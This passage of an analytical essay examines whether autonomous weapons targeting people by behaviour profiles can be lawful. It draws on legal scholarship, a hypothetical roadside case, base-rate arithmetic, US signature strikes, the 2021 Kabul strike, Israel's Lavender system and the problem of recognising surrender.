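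In a 2023 article, *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, the international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller argued that critics compare machines with a soldier who perceives accurately, reasons calmly and does what he intends. He drew on decades of psychological research to argue that no such soldier exists, least of all in combat. His point applies with some force to judging people by their behavior. A tired operator looking at a grainy night image may be no better than software at telling a bomber from a farmer, and may be more confident.

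Still, poor human judgment doesn't show that machines judge better, and humans write the profiles. If analysts wrongly believe that only insurgents dig at night, the drone will repeat their error every time it applies the profile.

Most of the benefits on the American list also don't require an autonomous weapon. Sensors can identify targets for a human who then decides, and the operator of a remote-controlled drone has no reason to fear for his life. Autonomy adds speed and lets the weapon keep working after the enemy has jammed the radio link. Whether that spares civilians depends on what the army would do otherwise. An autonomous drone that recognizes uniforms could save many lives if the army would otherwise shell the village, but it may only add deaths if the army would otherwise wait until the link came back.

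The number of strikes also matters, because an army that halves its error rate but strikes three times as often will kill 50 percent more people by mistake. The draft articles at least require a commander to consider alternatives, whereas paragraph 35 bis would forbid using the drone even when the alternative was shelling the village.

### Rivals who would not sign

According to the Lieber Institute, American delegates regularly argue that fixed standards of control would weaken their forces against "adversaries who face no such constraints". Their argument is about rules on human control, but it applies at least as well to a ban. If an army's drones need a human to approve each attack on a person, the enemy can stop those attacks by jamming the link, while its own drones keep attacking. Cheating would also be easy because the same machine can target tanks or people depending on its software,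 so inspectors could not count the forbidden ones as they count missiles.

Recent history supports the worry. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland joined the treaty banning anti-personnel mines in safer times. In 2025 all five moved to leave it, citing the threat from Russia, which never joined.

Bangladesh gave the most direct reply at the GGE's last session. According to the United Nations transcript, it called arms control "a calculation of security" and said that states limit weapons when that serves them better than keeping them. A government that fears its enemy's autonomous drones may gain more from a shared ban than it loses, but only if the enemy joins and complies. Negotiators could require the main military powers to ratify a treaty before it takes effect, but the 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests has never entered into force because of such a requirement.

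Opponents of the ban also tend to understate what armies could still do under it. Armies could use autonomous weapons against objects such as tanks, guns and enemy drones, and could attack infantry with drones that a human directs. They would lose the ability to hunt infantry without a link to a human operator, which could matter a great deal in a war like Ukraine's. In August, Ukraine called the GGE's text a solid basis but warned that any instrument's effectiveness will depend on states' readiness to accept it.

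### What lawyers think the law already says

The claim that existing law is enough depends on lawyers knowing what that law requires. Most of the legal literature covers autonomous weapons in general, so readers have to infer what each position implies for behavior profiles.

In *Out of the Loop* (2013), the American military lawyers Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher argued that autonomous weapons are not unlawful in themselves and that humans can make the necessary legal judgments when they program and launch them. They recognized that it would be hard to program a machine to deal with doubt. By their reasoning, targeting people by a behavior profile could be lawful if the weapon were reliable enough where the army used it.

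Peter Asaro, a philosopher who has campaigned against autonomous weapons, reached the opposite conclusion in the ICRC's journal in 2012. He argued that IHL implicitly requires a human to judge each decision to kill. If he is right, IHL already bars autonomous weapons from targeting people by profile, whether the profile describes their behavior or their uniforms.

In studies published in 2021 and 2023, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) found that states agree that international humanitarian law limits autonomous weapons but leave open what it requires of the people who use them. SIPRI's reading seems the most accurate description of the law, because the disagreement comes from four matters that the treaties do not settle.

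One question is what counts as a single attack. Additional Protocol I defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary" and requires those who plan them to do everything feasible to verify their targets. If a drone kills six people in one night, the officer responsible may have carried out one attack, which she could assess as a whole, or six, each needing its own verification. Asaro's view requires something like six separate verifications.

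Lawyers also disagree about when the attack begins. If it begins at activation, as the ICRC holds, the officer has to finish verifying before launch. If it begins when the drone selects a person, software that checks the target just before firing could count as part of the verification. The United States similarly says that software can carry out control. The amount of foresight required is also disputed. In September 2026 one delegation told the GGE that the legal standard is "prospective and not of perfect prediction", according to a United Nations transcript. That is surely right, but it leaves open how good an officer's prediction has to be.

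The treaties set no numerical threshold for doubt about whether a person is a civilian. When Britain ratified Additional Protocol I in 1998, it declared that the duty to treat a person as a civilian applies only where "substantial doubt" remains. The Pentagon's law of war manual used to deny that any presumption of civilian status existed. Under a 2023 revision, American forces must presume that people are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. An engineer who sets the threshold for matching a person to a profile has to turn these phrases into a number, which a soldier can apply them without doing.

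### A man digging beside a military road

Suppose an army supplies a base by a single road, and insurgents bury bombs beside the road at night. Hills block the radio link, so an officer sends a drone programmed to strike anyone who digs within five meters of the road after dark.

Burying a bomb is direct participation in hostilities, so the law of distinction allows the drone to kill a bomber while he digs. The officer intends to kill bombers, as the draft articles require. They would also let her use the weapon to keep enemy forces out of a place that is a military objective, and the roadside might qualify. But a farmer who steps onto the roadside is still a civilian, and because the drone detects only digging, it can't tell a farmer digging there from a bomber.

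How much doubt remains depends on who else digs there. If patrols have investigated forty night diggings on this stretch and found thirty-six bombs, and that pattern holds, the profile will be right 90 percent of the time. Two kilometers away, where farmers open irrigation channels at night, there might be thirty-six bombers among four hundred diggers, and the same drone running the same software with the same profile would be right 9 percent of the time.

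Nearly everyone would call the strikes among the irrigation channels unlawful. The two sides disagree about the first stretch. A lawyer who follows Schmitt and Thurnher could say that the patrols' record gives the officer good reason to think anyone digging there is a bomber, and that a sniper on the hill would shoot on the same evidence. A lawyer closer to the ICRC would answer that the presumption protects this man, and that thirty-six other men's bombs do not show what he is burying. The sniper can also keep watching until he sees a wire. Engineers could add the wire to the profile, but the drone would then miss some bombers and might still kill a man laying an electric cable.

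The law also requires feasible precautions. The draft articles mention warnings, monitoring and changes to the place and time of operation. The officer could announce a curfew, but a civilian who breaks it does not become a target. She could put a relay on the hill so that a human sees each digger before the drone strikes, or have a patrol clear the road at dawn. If she can do either without great danger, the autonomous strike is hard to defend even under the draft articles. Her case is strongest when a convoy must pass within the hour and she has no patrol to send.

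Limits on area and time narrow the dispute further. Ireland told the GGE in August that an operator's assessment becomes less reliable the longer a system operates and the larger the area it covers. An officer who has watched three hundred meters of empty roadside until dusk knows a good deal about the next hour there, but much less about the next month along forty kilometers, when a harvest or a broken water pipe could bring people out to dig. Lawyers on both sides would probably reject the month-long mission.

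That leaves the single hour on the short stretch, with good intelligence and no radio link. Asaro would say the strike is already unlawful. The ICRC would doubt that it was lawful and wants paragraph 35 bis to forbid it. Under the draft articles, it could be lawful if the officer acted in good faith and with due diligence. The United States says system logs could help investigators, and the drone's log would show that a man was digging. Unless they found a bomb, the investigators might never learn why he was digging, and they would have to judge the officer by what she had reason to believe when she launched the drone.

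## Evidence from drone strikes, Gaza and the problem of surrender

There is no confirmed case of an autonomous weapon targeting people, so the closest evidence on behavior profiles comes from American drone strikes and Israel's war in Gaza, where humans approved the attacks. This evidence can be used to judge the profiles and human approval, but not autonomous weapons. Supporters and opponents of a ban disagree about whether behavior reveals who may be attacked, whether human approval catches errors, and whether a machine can recognize someone who is surrendering or too badly hurt to fight.

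### Signatures, lawful and unlawful

American officials distinguished "personality strikes" on people they could name from signature strikes on people whose conduct fitted a pattern. Opinio Juris' *New Article on the Legality of Signature Strikes* (2012) cites a Reuters report that only 8 percent of the roughly 500 "militants" killed by drones between 2008 and 2010 were leaders or organizers whose names could have been known beforehand.

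In *One Hell of a Killing Machine* (2013), Kevin Jon Heller concluded that some signature strikes clearly comply with the duty of distinction and others do not. He asked whether the behavior that prompted a strike would make someone a lawful target, and whether the United States had enough evidence that the person was doing it. Ten years later, he criticized arguments against autonomous weapons for idealizing human soldiers.

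The UCLA International Institute (2013) reported a lecture in which he applied this test to several of the 14 or more signatures in use. He accepted strikes on people transporting weapons and on known al-Qaeda compounds. Carrying a gun was not enough, since nearly all men in Yemen carry one. He rejected three signatures outright: being a man of military age in an area of terrorist activity, consorting with known militants, and riding with other armed men in a truck through al-Qaeda territory. "Facilitating" terrorism would qualify if it meant guiding fighters or bringing them ammunition during a battle, but not if it meant feeding, lodging, financing or recruiting them.

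Better sensors can improve the evidence that someone fits a profile, but they don't make the profile a lawful basis for attack. Even if a drone counted the rifles in a truck perfectly, its operators would still have no lawful reason to attack the passengers. Bringing ammunition to a battle is legally sufficient grounds for attack, but from the air a crate of cartridges may look like a crate of tomatoes. Heller thought analysts could confirm certain signatures, such as behavior suggesting that someone belongs to an armed group, only by tracking people over time with the help of intercepted calls and informants. He doubted that the United States did this for lesser militants, or had such sources in Pakistan's tribal areas and parts of Yemen.

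The method has remained in use since those campaigns. CNN reported that American officers briefing lawmakers on more recent strikes admitted they did not know the names of the dead, whose actions had matched intelligence about "terrorist" activity.

### How rare fighters distort the results

Even a legally sound signature can pick out mostly the wrong people if fighters are rare. The profile of roadside bombers, for example, was right about one time in twelve. In a hypothetical province of 1,000,000 people, 1,000 of them fighters, a profile with the same error rates would flag 900 fighters and 9,990 other people.

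Suppose analysts then confine the search to a valley of 10,000 people where 500 of the fighters live:

| Invented case | Fighters flagged | Others flagged | Share of flagged people who are fighters |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Province, 1% of others flagged | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
| Valley, 1% of others flagged | 450 | 95 | 83% |
| Valley, 5% of others flagged | 450 | 475 | 49% |

Narrowing the area helps enormously as long as the error rate stays the same, but the rate may rise. Farmers in a valley full of fighters may carry guns, avoid checkpoints and travel at odd hours for their own safety. The last row shows the result if the profile therefore flags 5 percent of them instead of 1 percent.

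A second sign can help as much as a smaller area. If analysts checked everyone flagged in the province against another sign with the same error rates, about 810 fighters and 100 others would remain, so 89 percent of the matches would be right. This works only if the two signs are independent. Carrying a rifle and traveling with armed men are not independent, because a herder who does one for protection will often do the other.

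### Counting the dead

The American government's methods appear to have worked well, judging by its own figures. ODNI's *Summary of Information Regarding U.S. Counterterrorism Strikes Outside Areas of Active Hostilities* (2016), from the office that oversees the country's intelligence agencies, covers 473 strikes outside Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria between January 2009 and December 2015. It estimates that the strikes killed 2,372 to 2,581 combatants and 64 to 116 non-combatants, which would make non-combatants 2 to 5 percent of the dead.

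Outside organizations counted many more civilian deaths. ODNI acknowledged estimates from just over 200 to slightly more than 900. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Obama drone casualty numbers a fraction of those recorded by the Bureau* (2016) gives a range of 380 to 801, based on press reports, leaked documents, court papers and its own fieldwork. The Bureau's minimum for all deaths, 2,753, is fairly close to the official minimum of 2,436, so most of the dispute is about how many of the dead were civilians.

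ODNI offered three explanations for the gap. It said that the government had intelligence outsiders lacked, that it combined several kinds of evidence from before and after each strike, and that armed groups spread false reports. These could plausibly explain some of the gap, but outsiders can't check them without the intelligence. The New York Times had reported that the government in effect counted all military-age males in a strike zone as combatants unless intelligence later cleared them, a passage quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Targeted Killings and Signature Strikes*. ODNI denied that this was the rule and said its non-combatant figures included people for whom there was too little evidence either way.

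When analysts use the same signs to choose a target and to classify the body, their review can confirm a mistake. If they took a civilian for a fighter because he was with armed men, they will count him as one after the strike for the same reason. Richard Armitage, a former deputy secretary of state, made the point about reports of dead insurgents: "They could be insurgents, they could be cooks."

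Investigations on the ground can avoid this circularity. The Associated Press sent reporters to the sites of ten strikes in Pakistan and counted 138 militants and 56 civilians among the dead, or 29 percent civilians. But the ten strikes were not a random sample. Neither this count nor the larger ones give an error rate for behavior profiles, because they include strikes on named people and don't separate people wrongly identified as fighters from bystanders killed beside correctly identified ones.

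### Kabul, 29 August 2021

The public record of one strike is detailed enough to follow the reasoning behind it. On 26 August 2021, a bombing at Kabul airport killed 13 American service members and more than 100 civilians. Over the next few days, American forces received dozens of reports of further attacks by ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of Islamic State. Several mentioned a white Toyota Corolla. General Kenneth McKenzie, the commander of U.S. Central Command, described what followed at a press briefing (U.S. Central Command, 2021).

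Up to six drones were watching a compound the military linked to ISIS-K when a white Corolla pulled in at 8:52 a.m. on 29 August. Two men got out and collected a bag, and the drones followed the car for the rest of the day. It picked up a third man with a bag and stopped at a building that turned out to house an aid organization. The men unloaded bags and jugs there around 11:20, about when intelligence indicated an ISIS-K cell leader was dropping off supplies.

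In the afternoon, analysts watched men load the trunk and thought the cargo was explosives. It was probably water canisters, according to a New York Times story in the NZ Herald. At 4:51 the driver backed into a courtyard three kilometers from the airport, the closest he had come all day. A man walked up to the car, and the team took him for an accomplice. The team fired at 4:53, partly because hitting a parked car seemed less risky for bystanders.

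The missile killed three men and seven children. JURIST's *Military investigation finds US Kabul drone strike caused by errors* (2021) reports that the driver, Zemerai Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organization. Truthout's *Report Reveals US Lied About Afghan Civilians Killed in 2021 Drone Strike* quotes documents that the Times later obtained, which show that analysts inferred explosives from a package's "careful handling and size" and evasion from the driver's "erratic route".

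The Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, interviewed 29 people under oath, including 22 directly involved in the strike, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021). He blamed confirmation bias and communication breakdowns but found no violation of the laws of war, The Intercept (2021) reported. The strike team also missed a child who was visible just before the attack. The general did not fault the original intelligence, but told reporters that the mistake was probably in linking it to that particular house and car, according to Janes.

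McKenzie maintained that this "was not a rushed strike", but also that his forces had no time to develop a pattern of life. Another week of watching might have shown an aid worker's routine, but eight hours had only made the team more certain, because they interpreted each new observation in light of the first stop. The bag, the jugs and the route were therefore not independent clues. The car proved very little, since white Corollas are common in Kabul.

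An autonomous weapon would also have attacked if it had been programmed to give a white Corolla, a stop at a suspect compound and a heavy trunk the same weight the analysts did. Someone would have had to set those weights in advance. The weapon would have avoided the confirmation bias that built up among the analysts over the day, which is a real advantage.

Said called the Kabul strike "very unique" and warned against generalizing from it. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* disagreed and pointed to deeper problems in the methods. The strike shows that several trained people with hours to look can all make the same error, though one case can't show how often such errors happen.

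### Lavender and the twenty-second check

In Gaza, human approval was reportedly much quicker. In April 2024, *+972 Magazine*, an Israeli-Palestinian outlet, published an investigation by Yuval Abraham based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They described a program called Lavender that scored nearly everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. It was trained on data about known members of armed groups and searched for people who resembled them. The signs it looked for included sharing a WhatsApp group with a militant and often changing phones or addresses. People driven from their homes by bombing also change phones and addresses often.

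The officers said that Lavender, at its peak, had marked as many as 37,000 people. The army approved wide use of Lavender's lists after staff checked a sample of several hundred names and judged about 90 percent correct. One officer recalled spending 20 seconds on each target, mostly to confirm that the target was a man. At that rate, one person could review all 37,000 names in 26 eight-hour days.

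If the sample was representative, about 3,700 of the 37,000 were wrongly marked. That is roughly one in every 600 non-militants in a population of about 2.3 million, a far lower rate than in the invented province. Checking for a man's voice would save few of those wrongly marked, since the errors the officers described included police and civil defense workers, militants' relatives, and people who shared a militant's name.

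The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts must independently verify that each target is lawful. The Guardian then reported on a 2023 talk in which the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described using machine learning to find unknown members of a group based on known ones. He also stressed that people made the decisions. The evidence that such tools exist is therefore stronger than the evidence for the 20-second check, which comes from anonymous testimony that no outside body has been able to audit.

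Later reporting has not settled how often Lavender was wrong. In August 2025 the Guardian, *+972* and the Hebrew outlet Local Call reported that a classified Israeli database listed about 8,900 named fighters as dead or probably dead that May, when Gaza's health ministry had counted some 53,000 deaths. The military disputed the figures. Even if they are right, they are weak evidence of Lavender's error rate, because the death toll covers the whole war, including bystanders and people in buildings hit for other reasons, and the count of fighters leaves out any missing from the database.

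A 2026 article in Just Security describes a different Israeli effort, which used captured videos, facial recognition, intercepted calls and location data to find people who took part in the attack of 7 October 2023. This kind of search starts from a particular person's act, so it avoids the weakest inference in a behavior profile. But correctly identifying someone doesn't establish that attacking him is lawful. One target had driven a tractor through the border fence. If he was a civilian who belonged to no armed group, his participation ended long before anyone found him.

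The Israeli programs Lavender and the Gospel are often confused. Lavender rated people, while the Gospel proposed buildings and other structures to strike. A mistake by Lavender puts the wrong person on a list. A building proposed by the Gospel may be wrongly linked to an armed group, or correctly linked but full of families.

Both programs are decision-support systems, so a ban limited to autonomous weapons would not cover them. The ban would apply if the army connected Lavender to drones that struck without approval, but the army could avoid it by having an officer spend 20 seconds approving each strike. To cover that practice, states would need a rule on targeting by profile that applies whether a person or a machine fires, or a rule on how much time and evidence a person must have when approving a strike.

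### Recognizing surrender

In *Twenty Seconds to Comply* (2015), the philosopher Robert Sparrow more or less assumes that engineers have solved the problem of telling soldiers from civilians, at least for some kinds of warfare. He argues that recognizing surrender would still be hard for machines because surrender is a matter of intention. A soldier has to want to stop fighting and make this plain to the enemy, and the signs he uses vary with the place and the type of unit.

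No single sign of surrender has legal force everywhere. The ICRC notes that Belgium and France treat a white flag as surrender, while Canada and the United States treat it as a wish to negotiate. It adds that to a sensor, a man laying down his rifle to raise his hands may look much like one about to raise it to his shoulder.

Some soldiers feign surrender, which is a war crime if they do it to kill or injure the enemy. If a drone spared everyone with raised hands, soldiers could raise theirs until it left and then resume fighting. Sparrow points out that some of them might have surrendered honestly. A drone can't take prisoners, so if no troops come to collect them, they may eventually be entitled to rejoin the fight. *The legal and practical elements of surrender in international humanitarian law*, published by DCAF, a Geneva center on security governance, likewise treats the attempt to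 surrender as only the start of a process that the other side has to complete.

Sparrow considers three standards for how well a machine would have to perform: matching what soldiers actually do, matching what they would do if they took every reasonable care, or coming close to perfection. He leaves the choice open. The first standard is the natural one for anybody who mainly wants fewer deaths, and Trabucco and Heller, in *Beyond the Ban*, also compare autonomous weapons with human soldiers. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) responds directly to the surrender objection and defends autonomous weapons as a step toward less brutal war, despite "their very real limitations".

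Defenders can also say that armies lawfully use artillery, which can't detect surrender. Sparrow gives the example of a ship that surrenders when a torpedo is already in the water, which he considers a tragedy but not a crime. He describes the torpedo as being on a "tight leash" because someone has just looked at the target and it has little time left to surrender. A weapon on a "long leash" searches for hours among targets that nobody has checked. The comparison with artillery works for a drone sent at a squad its operator can see, but it is much weaker for one that searches a forest all night and finds men who surrendered an hour earlier.

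Additional Protocol I protects anyone who, "in the circumstances, should be recognized" as out of the fight. A gunner ten kilometers away cannot see raised hands, which gives him an excuse for firing on someone who is surrendering. A drone's camera may record the raised hands clearly while its software ignores them, and in that case the army seems to have no such excuse.

The law also forbids denying quarter. Commanders do not have to offer the enemy a chance to surrender before attacking, but an officer who releases a long-leash weapon knows that it will fail to recognize attempts to surrender, even if she doesn't want it to. Sparrow thinks the case depends on whether the rule requires armies to protect the opportunity to surrender or only forbids them to deny it on purpose.

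Arkin's point that a robot can hold its fire where a frightened soldier would shoot also applies to surrender. An army could program a drone to wait at any sign of surrender and contact a human operator. That would save lives where the radio link worked, but armies want autonomy largely for places where radio links fail.

### Soldiers who surrendered to machines

Russian soldiers have surrendered to Ukrainian drones since at least 2023. In May of that year, near Bakhmut, a soldier in a trench signaled to a drone that he wanted to surrender. Its operators dropped him a note telling him to follow the drone, and he walked to Ukrainian lines. In July 2025, Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade said it had taken prisoners in the Kharkiv region using only drones and ground robots. The Russian soldiers held up a sign after a robot carrying explosives approached their shelter.

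In both cases, people controlled the machines remotely and decided to accept the surrender. These episodes show that a human can recognize surrender from a video feed and that a machine can lead prisoners away, but they don't show that software could recognize it. Human control does not guarantee mercy, since footage from the war shows operators striking men who appear to be wounded.

Ukraine has also published instructions for surrendering to a drone, which suggests a partial solution. Software can already pick out raised arms in good video, so an agreed gesture would be much easier to detect than every possible sign of surrender. Sparrow considered a similar idea, an electronic "surrender beacon", and objected that troops who had lost theirs could not surrender. A gesture needs no equipment, but a soldier who had never heard of it or had a broken arm would have the same problem. Armies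 would need to show how often a weapon spares surrendering people in smoke, at night and when an enemy is trying to fool it, and none appears to have published such a test.

Wounded soldiers are even harder to recognize than surrendering ones, because they may give no signal at all. The law allows an attack on a sleeping soldier but not on an unconscious one, and on a thermal camera both are warm shapes lying still. A weapon could spare everyone who is not moving, but then it would also spare snipers. If it doesn't, it will eventually kill someone who could no longer fight.
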